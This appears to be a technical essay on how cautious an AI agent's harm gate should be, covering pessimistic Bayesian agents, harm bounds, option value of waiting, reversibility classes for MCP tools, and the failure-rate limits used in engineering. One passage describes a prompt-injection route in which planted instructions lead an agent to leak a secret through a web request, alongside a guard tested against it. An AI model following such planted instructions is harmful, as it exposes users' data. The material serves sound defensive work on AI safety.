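The proof imagines a twin of the true model that makes the same predictions until a certain event, such as the deletion of a live database, and predicts zero reward forever after it. Until the deletion, both models fit the data equally well, so observations can't change the ratio of their weights. If the twin is in the ambiguity set, the worst-case value of deleting the database is zero. The agent then picks another plan, or calls the mentor if every plan has a worst case of zero. The twin must be in the set whenever its weight is above 1 − β, because the total weight of the models left out is less than that.

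The argument can fail if misleading data push down the weights of the true model and its twin. A standard result on random processes limits this risk: the probability that the true model's weight ever falls to a fraction 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. If w is the twin's starting weight, the theorem comes to

probability that the agent causes the event first ≤ (1 − β) / w

If w is one in a thousand and the designer wants a failure probability δ of 1%, β must be 0.99999. An agent with a β of 0.95 would be far from pessimistic enough for such an event.

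The bound depends on w, which is unrelated to how bad the event is. Under a prior that favours simple theories, w mostly reflects how easily the event can be described. If two events are equally simple to describe, the agent is equally reluctant to cause either, even if one is sending the company's first email in Portuguese and the other is deleting its first live database. This is a drawback of not having to define harm. The protection also lapses once there is a precedent. After the mentor has deleted one live database, the theorem no longer covers deleting live databases in general. It covers only narrower events, such as deleting a particular database, whose twins usually start with less weight. The theorem also covers only events that the agent's models have enough computing power to detect.

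A pessimistic agent can still behave differently from its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, although heads earns a reward of 1 and tails only ½. Whatever the value of β, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time.

Cohen and Hutter fix a single β for the agent's whole life. Making β rise with the stakes is a natural extension of their work, since the ambiguity sets for increasing values of β are nested, but it has no theorem of its own. The nested sets form a confidence ranking, and a rule that assigns a β to each level of stakes is a cautiousness coefficient. However, the safety proof requires the twin to be in the ambiguity set whenever the agent might cause the event. If the agent lowers β for actions that look minor, it is protected only when it knows in advance which actions might cause the event, and Cohen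 and Hutter wanted to avoid relying on that knowledge. A designer could keep some of the protection by setting a minimum β for all actions and raising β above that minimum when the stakes are high.

### Four models of one action

Suppose the agent has four models of what an action will do.

| Model | Belief | Running total | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
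| C | 0.015 | 0.995 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.005 | 1 | 1 |

With β at 0.95, the agent considers models A and B, and the worst case is a 1% chance of harm. At 0.99 it also considers model C, and the worst case rises to 30%. At 0.999 it adds model D and must treat harm as certain.

If the action earns €50 when it goes well, the break-even rule uses these worst cases to set the largest loss the agent will risk. At β = 0.95 the agent accepts a possible loss of up to €4,950, at 0.99 only €117, and at 0.999 none. An ordinary Bayesian agent would average over all four models, estimate a 1.03% chance of harm and accept a loss of up to about €4,800. The agent with β = 0.95 therefore accepts a slightly larger loss than one that isn't pessimistic at all, because the 2% of its belief that it ignores accounts for more than nine-tenths of the expected harm.

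With a lower β of 0.89, the agent considers only model A, sees no risk, and would delete the company's €5 million database, even though the expected loss by its own beliefs is about €51,500. Keeping β at 0.99 for everything is also a problem, because the agent would refuse an action with €1,000 at stake that would earn €39 on average. These figures support letting β rise with the stakes, because the models that a low β leaves out matter most when the possible loss is large.

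On the Bayesian reading of δ, the agent can set β = 1 − δ, because it believes with probability less than 1 − β that the true model lies outside its ambiguity set. The earlier schedule, δ = c/H, then gives a β of 0.96 for the file edit, 0.9999 for the email and 0.9999996 for the deletion. If the four models described all three actions, the edit would have a 1% chance of harm in the worst case. The agent would go ahead with it, since the edit breaks even at 50%. The email and the deletion would be certain to cause harm in the worst case, so the agent would refer both to a person.

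However, caution increases in jumps as β rises. Raising β from 0.95 to 0.975 leaves the worst case unchanged, but raising it further to 0.985 multiplies the worst case by thirty. The result also depends on how the agent divides its belief among models. If it split model C into ten equally likely variants, model D would rank above all of them. At β = 0.984, the worst case would then be 100% instead of 30%, even though the agent's overall beliefs would be the same.

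### A harm bound for every step

Bengio and colleagues choose the ambiguity set slightly differently, which makes it easier to connect to δ. They also rank models by current weight, but a model stays in the set if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. A smaller α therefore gives a larger set. Model C has a weight of 0.015 out of a running total of 0.995, so it stays if α is no more than about 1.5%. Model D stays if α is no more than 0.5%. The worst case is therefore 1% when α is 5%, 30% when α is 1%, and 100% when α is 0.4%.

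Their main bound requires that

α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory)

If this holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the set, at any step and for any action the agent considers. This is because, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior weight, a bound that Cohen and Hutter also use. That level is above α, and a theory with a weight above α can't be excluded from the set.

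The designer doesn't know which theory is true, so they have to guess its prior weight, assuming it is among the theories considered. If the prior weight is one in a thousand and δ is 1%, α must be below 0.00001. Dividing δ by ten also divides the largest permitted α by ten, so a schedule for δ determines a schedule for α.

Bengio and colleagues' result supports using a smaller α for more harmful actions, though they don't propose this themselves. For each value of α, their bound holds for all steps and all actions at once, so a gate could use one α for file edits and a much smaller one for deletions, and both guarantees would still hold. The failure probabilities of the two classes don't add up, because if the true theory is in the smaller set used for edits, it is also in the larger set used for deletions. The probability that either set ever leaves it out is therefore at most the δ for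 edits.

They also offer a simpler gate for data that consist of independent draws from one fixed source. It picks the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, then uses that theory's harm probability. With the four models, D scores 0.005 and C scores 0.0045, so the gate would use D's estimate and treat harm as certain. The guarantee for this gate holds only once there are enough data, and the theorem doesn't specify how much is enough.

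### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both gates on a variant of the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. Each of the 10 arms had some combination of 10 possible features, and its average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. The agent began with equal belief in all 1,024 possible lists and learned from the noisy rewards it received. If a single reward exceeded a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The arms with the highest average rewards were therefore also the most dangerous, which the experimenters intended to represent a conflict between profit and safety. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

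The experimenters compared their gates with one that averaged over all theories and one that was given the true theory, which the others lacked. Each gate blocked any arm whose estimated probability of explosion was above a harm limit, and they tried several limits. When α was close to 0, their gates blocked almost every action, even under the looser limits, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, their gates rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, their gates performed much like the averaging gate, sometimes with less reward and more explosions.

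The harm limit also mattered. With a limit of 10%, even the cheating gate allowed many explosions, because taking a 10% risk 25 times in a row leads to an explosion in about 93% of episodes.

In a separate run, the experimenters had the agent choose arms at random and switched off explosions and refusals so that they could compare the gate's estimates with the true harm probabilities. For arms with a true harm probability of 50%, a gate with a large α usually underestimated the danger. Across all arms, its estimates were still high enough in most cases because it overestimated the risk of safer arms. Similarly, if the company checks its gate on all actions together, most of them will be file edits, and a good overall score could hide bad estimates for deletions.

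Each list had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem requires an α below about 0.00005 for a δ of 5% and guarantees nothing for any α above about 0.001. The guarantee therefore applies only when α is so small that the gate becomes extremely conservative. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, as in Cohen and Hutter's design. All explosions in the experiment were equally harmful, so it didn't test whether an α that varies with the stakes would do better than a fixed one.

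### Whether it is incoherent to let scale matter

A critic can object that the governor has two probabilities for the same event. He acts as if a red ball had a chance of 1 in 100,000 when the bet is small and 1 in 100 when it is large. The classic argument against inconsistent probabilities is the Dutch book, a set of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss.

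Hill answers that the governor's beliefs stay the same and only his willingness to rely on them changes. He compares beliefs to tools, since a medium-sized hammer is enough for a bookcase but demolishing a building takes a wrecking ball. He also points out that the Dutch book argument for a single probability assumes that people would buy and sell a bet at the same price, and that this price is a fixed fraction of the prize, whatever the prize's size.

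The second assumption is easy to doubt. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, imagines an urn with 100 black and white balls, of which at least 10 are black. Someone has drawn two balls with replacement, and one was black. This person might pay $1 million for a bet that wins $10 million on black, but much more than 10 cents for a bet that wins $1 on black. Hill sees nothing irrational in this. In his 2025 talk, he cites experiments in which people's aversion to uncertainty varied with scale, though this isn't evidence of how people should behave.

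Hill also proves that nobody can make a Dutch book against his rule. Because the sets are nested, at least one distribution belongs to all of them. For any bet, the agent pays at most the lowest expected value in the relevant set, so it never pays more than the expected value under that shared distribution. A collection of bets bought on those terms can't lose in every possible outcome. This is a convincing answer for bets offered at the same time, but someone could still split a large bet into small ones that the agent will accept.

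Departures from Bayesian decision theory are harder to defend when decisions are made over time, because they can lead an agent to make a sequence of choices that it would have rejected as a whole. Hill replies that other rules based on sets of probabilities face the same criticism, and that the Bayesian's trouble with severe uncertainty matters more. But according to Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, many philosophers and economists think that the costs of bringing poorly known probabilities into decision theory outweigh the benefits.

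Peden and colleagues also simulated players betting on a coin of unknown bias, who saw four new tosses before each of 1,000 bets. The best ordinary Bayesian player did at least as well as every rival tested so far, including players who used sets of probabilities. They found problems with the coherence and performance of Alpha Cut, another method that ranks distributions by plausibility. They did not test Hill's rule, which is meant for decisions that risk a rare and enormous loss, and the coin bets carried no such risk. The simulations still suggest that this kind of caution helps little in small, repeated decisions.

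A more practical difficulty is that always choosing by the worst case can mean giving up a large expected gain to avoid a much smaller expected loss. By declining the large urn bet, the governor gives up an expected $9.99 million if his advisers are right, and avoids an expected loss of only $100,000 if there are 10,000 red balls. A governor who could afford the $1 billion loss and averaged over these two possibilities would decline only if he were about 99% sure that the advisers were wrong. But Hill notes that the same confidence ranking also works with a rule that mixes the worst and best cases in the set. If the governor gave the two equal weight, he would value the large bet at about $5 million and accept it.

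## Why irreversibility calls for more confidence than size of harm alone

The governor's GM maize threatened a bigger and more lasting loss than the factory did. Poor harvests are temporary, but nobody can remove the maize's genes once pollen has spread them through the ordinary crop. Hill's rule depends only on the size of the possible loss. Economists have a separate argument for treating permanent losses with more care, and it applies even to someone who is completely confident in their own probabilities.

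### The value of waiting

The company's agent is about to delete a folder of old project files to save €10 in storage fees. If someone still needs the files and no other copy exists, the company would lose €1,000. The former project leader knows whether that is the case but is away until tomorrow, and waiting would cost €1.

If the agent had to decide today, it could delete the folder under the break-even rule when the probability of harm is at most 10/1,010, or 0.99%. But the agent can wait and ask first, so deleting today has to be better than waiting. If nobody needs the files, deleting today earns €10 and waiting earns €9, a gain of €1 from deleting today. If somebody does need them, deleting today loses €1,000 and waiting loses €1, an extra loss of €999. By the break-even formula, the maximum acceptable probability of harm is therefore 1/(1 + 999), or 0.1%.

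If an outside archive held a copy and charged €20 to restore it, acting hastily would cost only €19 when the files turned out to be needed. The limit would then be 1/(1 + 19), or 5%.

| Folder | Limit if the agent must decide today | Limit if it can ask first for €1 |
|---|---|---|
| No other copy exists | 0.99% | 0.1% |
| An archive can restore it for €20 | 33% | 5% |

Both folders hold files worth €1,000 to anyone who needs them. A rule based on that figure alone would set a limit of 0.99% for both, which is ten times too loose for the first folder and five times too strict for the second. If the archive restored files for free, the agent should never wait, because deleting the folder would be the cheapest way to find out whether anyone needed it.

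The argument comes from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a paper by Claude Henry from the same year showed that people should be slower to make an irreversible investment if they expect to learn more about its benefits. Someone who preserves a forest today can still clear it next year, after learning what it is worth. Clearing it today removes the value of that information, because the decision can no longer be changed.

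Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines this value in a model with two periods. In simplified form it is

option value = E[max(A, R)] − max(E[A], E[R])

where A is the value of acting, R is the value of refraining and E stands for the expected value. The first term is what a person expects to get by learning the truth and then choosing. The second is what they expect if they choose beforehand. The difference is never negative, since a person who learns the truth can always make the choice they would have made without it. With a 0.5% chance that someone needs the files, the agent expects €9.95 if it chooses after learning the truth and €4.95 if it chooses now. The option value is €5, so the agent should pay €1 to wait. Fisher measures benefits in money, so the result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

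The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, stresses that waiting has no value if it teaches the agent nothing. The project leader's answer may also be only partly informative. If she would recognise only half of the cases in which someone needs the files, the limit for deleting today is 0.2%. If she would recognise only one in ten, asking isn't worth €1 and the limit returns to 0.99%.

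The 0.1% limit is the price of an answer divided by the loss, so it has the same form as the earlier schedule δ = c/H. That schedule already accounts for information the agent can get today, as long as H is the loss that remains after any recovery. It doesn't account for information that only becomes available later. If a payroll program reads the database only in December, an agent that checks a three-month log in June won't find the program.

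There are few estimates of how much option value matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about their value justified more conservation, but this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Similarly, an agent's error in estimating a loss could easily matter more than a failure to count the value of waiting.

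### When the prospect of learning favours acting sooner

Deleting a folder is an all-or-nothing choice. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, note that the 1974 papers established their result for choices of that kind, or for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount invested. When an agent has to choose an amount, such as how many promotional emails to send this month, the prospect of learning sometimes justifies doing more now.

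Epstein (1980) found a condition that can settle whether the prospect of better information should make a person commit less or more today. Better information spreads out the beliefs the person may hold tomorrow. The person should commit less if this spread lowers the average value of having committed one more unit today, and more if it raises that value. In one of his examples, a firm buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If the firm expects to learn the price, it buys fewer machines when workers can easily replace them and more when they can't.

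Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, study consumption of a product that builds up over time and may prove toxic. The prospect of better science gives people less reason to worry now, because they will be able to adapt better once they know more. But it also gives them a reason to consume less now, because they will react more strongly to what they learn, which makes their future less predictable. In the cases that Gollier and colleagues could solve, the prospect of better science leads people to consume less now only if their prudence, which measures how strongly they save against future risks, is more than twice their risk aversion. With a common type of utility function, this requires a relative risk aversion below 1, and published estimates range from 0.1 to 100.

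Gollier and colleagues then add irreversibility by assuming that nobody can remove the product faster than it decays. In a simulation with a risk aversion of 0.5, the best information they considered cut today's consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 with irreversibility. With a risk aversion of 2, the effects of information and irreversibility opposed each other, and better information sometimes raised consumption. Irreversibility always favoured caution, but its effect wasn't always the larger of the two.

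Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that such competing effects leave the case for precaution with a weak economic basis. Ten years earlier, Narain and colleagues had argued that several conditions in the literature, including the one on prudence, are sufficient for the effect but not necessary, and that the real exceptions are special cases, probably of little practical importance. The original result still covers the database deletion, which is all or nothing, if the company values money in proportion to its amount.

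A more common difficulty for an agent is that waiting can be irreversible too. For example, an attacker may have stolen an employee's password. If the agent locks the account, the employee loses a morning's work, but if it waits an hour, the attacker could copy the customer list, which can't be undone. By the same argument, it is then better to lock the account at once.

### Learning when errors are permanent

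The agent in the folder example knew what could go wrong and whom to ask. An agent that has to learn about its surroundings from experience is in a harder position. Most learning algorithms with proven performance rely on trying every kind of behaviour. According to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), this works only if the agent can later make up for any mistake, as theorists assume it can.

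A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. One of an agent's two possible actions leads to high reward forever (Heaven), and the other leads to low reward forever (Hell). The agent can't know in advance which is which. It can't ignore an untried action that might lead to Heaven, but trying that action isn't safe either, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

Theorists have usually avoided the problem by letting the agent start over or by assuming that it can get from any state to any other. Others judge the agent only on how well it acts from its current state. An agent in Hell performs perfectly by that standard, because no action there is better than another. Plaut and colleagues place Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantees in this last group.

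Plaut and colleagues design an agent that starts with no knowledge of its environment and never restarts, but can ask a mentor for help. The agent first predicts what the mentor would do. If it has seen the mentor choose that action in a sufficiently similar situation, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks and copies the mentor's choice. It also sometimes asks at random to improve its predictions. Over a run of T steps, the number of questions and the agent's total shortfall in reward compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than T. In a long enough run, the agent therefore rarely asks and earns almost as much reward per step as the mentor, on average.

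The proof shows why permanent errors require a stricter standard. An irreparable error on the first step can reduce the reward on every later step, so the total expected damage from such errors must fall towards zero as the run length T grows. The agent achieves this by requiring a closer match with past cases for longer runs. If a single number describes each situation, a run 100 times as long requires a match ten times as close.

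The guarantee weakens as situations take more numbers to describe. With n numbers per situation, the limit on questions over T steps grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constant factors, this allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps when n is 1, and about 530,000 when n is 10. The guarantee also requires the agent to measure similarity perfectly, which nobody knows how to do, and the mentor's choice in one situation to be nearly as good in any similar one. Two databases called "orders-test" and "orders-live" could look almost identical to the agent, although deleting the first is harmless and deleting the second is a disaster. The agent may also learn to repeat the mentor's mistakes, since the mentor is its standard.

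### Three ways to use reversibility

A designer can build reversibility into the estimate of harm, into δ or into the choice of safeguards.

The simplest method is to multiply the harm of every irreversible action by a fixed factor. For the folder with no copy, a factor of about ten would lower the limit from 0.99% to the correct 0.1%. But that factor is right only because the delay costs a tenth of the gain. If the delay cost €5, the right factor would be two, and if there were nothing to learn, it would be one. A fixed factor also still applies after the agent has learned all it can. If a 0.5% chance of harm remained after the project leader's reply and nobody else knew more, deleting the folder would still earn €4.95 on average, but a gate that multiplied the harm by ten would forbid it.

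A more accurate limit uses the loss that remains after recovery, including the chance that recovery fails. If the archive's copy is unreadable in 2% of cases, the expected loss from a wrong deletion rises from €20 to about €40, and the limit for deleting today falls from 5% to 2.5%. If nobody has tested the archive and half of its copies are unreadable, the limit is about 0.2%, so a backup this unreliable is worth little more than having none.

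Lowering δ for irreversible actions doesn't change the estimate of harm, and a short table of classes is easy for staff to audit. But reversibility doesn't measure severity. Publishing the wrong lunch menu is as irreversible as publishing the customer list, and a gate that gave both the same small δ would require far more evidence than the menu warrants. A smaller δ also leaves the harm limit ε unchanged, and it can't help the agent to act when no further evidence exists.

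Third, irreversibility changes which safeguards are available. The company can let the agent take a reversible action, watch for trouble and undo the damage. With an irreversible action, any protection has to come first. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that detection and reversal cannot work against irreversible harm, so only prevention can. Their proof depends heavily on the assumption that review can't intercept the action, but a person who must approve each deletion before it runs can intercept it.

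Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, reach a similar conclusion for agents whose users change their minds partway through a task. Once the agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, better planning can't help. This follows from their definition of irreversible, but their remedies are useful. Developers can give tools a way to undo or compensate for their effects, or arrange the work so that irreversible steps come last.

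For example, the company could replace its delete command with one that disconnects a database for a month before erasing it. A mistake would then usually break a program, and staff could fix it by reconnecting the database. The €5 million loss would occur only if nobody noticed within the month. This is the strongest of these methods where it is possible, because it still works when the agent's probabilities are wrong. The gate's δ then mainly has to guard against an outage and the small chance that nobody notices.

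### Labels for 536 tools

All of these methods depend on knowing which actions can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose a scheme called Reversibility Classes and apply it to 536 tools on 20 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI agents call outside software.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 |
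| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

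An unknown tool counts as R4. The class can also depend on how the agent uses a tool and what it has permission to do. If only an administrator can restore a file, the change isn't R1 for the agent, even though a backup exists.

MCP already lets a tool's developer attach hints, such as that the tool only reads data or that it may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into classes and compared them with their own draft labels for the 481 tools where this was possible. Of the 118 tools where the two differed, the hints were stricter for 85 and looser for 33, and the looser ones are the greater concern. For ten tools labelled R4, the hints implied no effect. For 20 tools, an agent that relied on the hints would have skipped an approval that the labels required.

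These disagreements don't show which side is wrong, because the labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches, and rated 148 of them. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67 and lower for six. He agreed with only one of the 31 R1 labels and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. This discrepancy is serious because R1 is the class in which an agent may change things without asking first. The review suggests that the definitions leave too much room for judgement, though it doesn't measure accuracy because it wasn't independent. Some differences came from assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it.

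### Disclosure

Sending information to outsiders is R4 in this scheme, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards, because deleting it doesn't make people forget what they have read. A company that adopts the scheme can't lower the class.

By this standard, the email to 10,000 customers is as irreversible as the database deletion. Zhai and colleagues, however, class a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Which classification fits depends on the harm. A correction can repair most of the damage from a wrong price, but none of the damage from attaching the customer list by mistake. The gate therefore has to check the message's contents as well as the tool that sends it.

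Tools that seem only to read can also disclose information. To fetch a web page, an agent sends out an address, and an attacker who has planted instructions in a document may trick the agent into including a secret in that address. Waghmare and Sufi therefore built a guard that tracks the whole session. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every tool that could send data out as R4 unless all the destinations are on an approved list.

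The researchers tested the guard by replaying 2,158 recorded runs, all with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 runs, an attacker had succeeded and the researchers could link the success to a particular action. The guard would have required approval before all 29 of these actions, while a simpler rule that required approval for every write would have caught 18. The guard caught the other 11 because it treated web requests as possible leaks. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have produced 1,904 approval requests, only nine more than the simpler rule, although both would have interrupted the user about 1.6 times per run. A replay can't show what the agent or the user would have done after an interruption.

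### Whether undoing works

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some common recovery procedures restore what they should. Restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's edit but also erased anything a colleague had written since. A procedure that merged the versions kept the colleague's work if it was in a separate paragraph. If the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, it stopped and left the file as it was.

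Databases had a similar problem. If the agent created a table and someone else then added a row, deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had at the start but also deleted the new row. In Git, a system that records versions of software, the documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) worked in ordinary cases, but during an unfinished merge it lost the markers that recorded the merge. If a colleague had made a later commit, the command removed that commit from the current version and left the agent's in place.

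Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three. A single label for "close tab" can't cover all of these cases, because whether the effects can be undone depends on the browser and the page.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these small, artificial tests to probe particular claims, so the tests don't show how often recovery fails in practice. The tests also made changes one after another, whereas in a real company a colleague might be editing a file while the agent restores it. Still, they show that an action can become harder to undo with time. Restoring yesterday's copy of a database does little harm if nobody has used the database since, but it erases 3,000 orders if customers have placed them in the meantime. The loss that sets δ should therefore include the work that others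 are likely to do before anyone notices the mistake.

### Searching for an inverse action

In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the gate looks for a way to undo an action before allowing it. A person first records how each tool's effects can be reversed. A tool may have an exact inverse, an inverse that works only under certain conditions, or a compensating action that leaves some loss. Tools that use something up permanently or affect the outside world score zero. For each proposed call, the gate searches these records, checks any conditions against the current data and assembles a sequence of steps that should undo the call.

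Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. For a compensating action, the score is the author's confidence in the record multiplied by the share of value that compensation preserves. For example, a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 10% give 0.81. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. A sequence of ten steps that each scored 0.81 would therefore pass, even though all ten would work only about 12% of the time if the scores were independent chances of success.

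Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six language models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. The average task reward improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. On the airline tasks, scored from 0 to 1, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18, while the two strongest did worse. The gate never carried out the inverse sequences it found, and the rewards measured completed tasks, not harm prevented.

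The search may have contributed nothing to those gains. In a separate test with one model on the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues set the gate to accept only exact inverses. The airline's records contained none, so the gate blocked almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system.

On the shop's tasks, five of the six models did worse with the gate. It most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, because they had effects outside the shop's records. But customers can ask for these, and a mistaken return usually costs the shop little. A gate that scores only reversibility doesn't account for this, so it also needs an estimate of how much harm a mistake could do.

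## What very small failure probabilities cost and what limits them

Engineers have long sorted failures by severity and set a permitted probability for each class. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for aircraft makers, which replaced a 1988 circular. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) compiles the limits from the FAA, IEC 61508 (an international standard for electronic safety systems) and EN 1990 (the European standard for structural design).

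| Standard | Class | Highest permitted probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| FAA guidance | Minor: discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 per flight hour |
| FAA guidance | Major: much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| FAA guidance | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million per flight hour |
| FAA guidance | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
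| IEC 61508 | Safety integrity level (SIL) 1 | 1 in 100,000 per hour |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 2 | 1 in a million per hour |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million per hour |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million per hour |
| EN 1990 | Greenhouses and storage buildings | 1 in 75,000 per year |
| EN 1990 | Homes and offices | 1 in 770,000 per year |
| EN 1990 | Grandstands and concert halls | 1 in 10 million per year |

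The IEC figures apply to systems in frequent or continuous use. For a system that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the limits on the chance of failure each time it is needed range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000.

The one-in-a-billion limit for a single type of failure is a share of the limit for the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, designers aim for less than one accident in 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. They assume that about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, so each must occur less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of suffering one particular failure of this kind within 30 years.

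The American building standard ASCE 7-22 also tightens its limits for failures that come without warning. In Zamalloa-Chion's figures, the limit for homes and most businesses is about 1 in 33,000 a year for an ordinary structural failure, but about 1 in 1.4 million for a failure that is sudden and spreads. People can leave a building that sags slowly, so the reasoning resembles the case for extra caution with irreversible actions.

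All these numbers limit how often a failure may happen, so they correspond to the harm limit ε. An engineer who certifies that an aircraft meets a failure rate of one in a billion may be only 95% sure that it does, so the limit does not mean 99.9999999% confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes the same distinction in safety cases, the structured arguments that developers write to show that a system is safe enough. If a safety case claims that a system's cyber risk is acceptable, the person in charge still has to ask how likely that claim is to be true.

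IEC 61508 comes closest to a δ schedule. Its safety integrity level also affects how rigorously developers must satisfy the standard's requirements, according to Omron, a maker of industrial controls. More rigour makes a false certificate less likely, which is also the purpose of a smaller δ.

### The price of a smaller δ and a smaller ε

For a Hoeffding margin of a given width, the data needed is proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is the failure probability. Cutting δ from 5% to one in a million therefore takes about 4.6 times as much data, and cutting it from 5% to one in a billion takes about 6.9 times as much.

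A smaller ε is far more expensive, because a tester who sees no failures needs about ln(1/δ)/ε trials.

| Harm limit ε | Trials at δ = 5% | Trials at δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 (break-even for the deletion) | 300,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1 in a billion (catastrophic aircraft failure) | 3 billion | 14 billion |

At one trial per second, three billion trials take 95 years. If one trial fails, the tester needs 4.7 billion. A Hoeffding margin would require 1.5 billion billion trials even with no failures, because halving the margin takes four times the data.

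A designer can quote a very small δ with little extra testing, so an impressive δ should be treated with suspicion. The formulas assume that the trials are independent, that they resemble the cases the agent will meet, and that the tester recognises every failure. δ covers only the chance that the sample was lucky, not the chance that these assumptions are wrong. If the company tests its agent on copies of small, well-documented databases, a million clean trials provide little evidence about how it will behave on a large, undocumented one.

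### Why testing cannot show a rate of one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculate how long it would take to test a flight computer that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a test of one copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and testers can rarely afford more than ten.

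Engineers can also repair each bug as they find it and extrapolate from the improvement, but this doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

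Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In their data from a command and control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

They also give a simple rule. If a system has run for t hours without a failure and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another t hours without one is 50%. The observer would therefore need to see a billion failure-free hours to expect even odds of a billion more. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours but claims even odds of a million must essentially have believed the claim before the test began.

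A method's good record on earlier projects gives only limited support for a very small δ. If the method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, and the observer began with no view about its success rate, the probability that it works the eleventh time is 11/12, or about 92%. That is far too low to support a δ of one in a million.

Mathematical proof can replace some testing, but Littlewood and Strigini see two difficulties with it. A proof may contain an error, though they expected better techniques to make this much less likely. A proof also applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. For example, an agent could prove that no program on a list uses the database, but the list could be missing a program that does.

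Systems that seldom make decisions are a partial exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 16 days. The company's agent is more like this system than like a flight computer, since it seldom deletes a database and can be tested quickly on simulated ones. But the testers must also check whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that this can take much longer than running the test. Whether a deletion was right, for example, may depend on whether a program that runs once a year needs the database.

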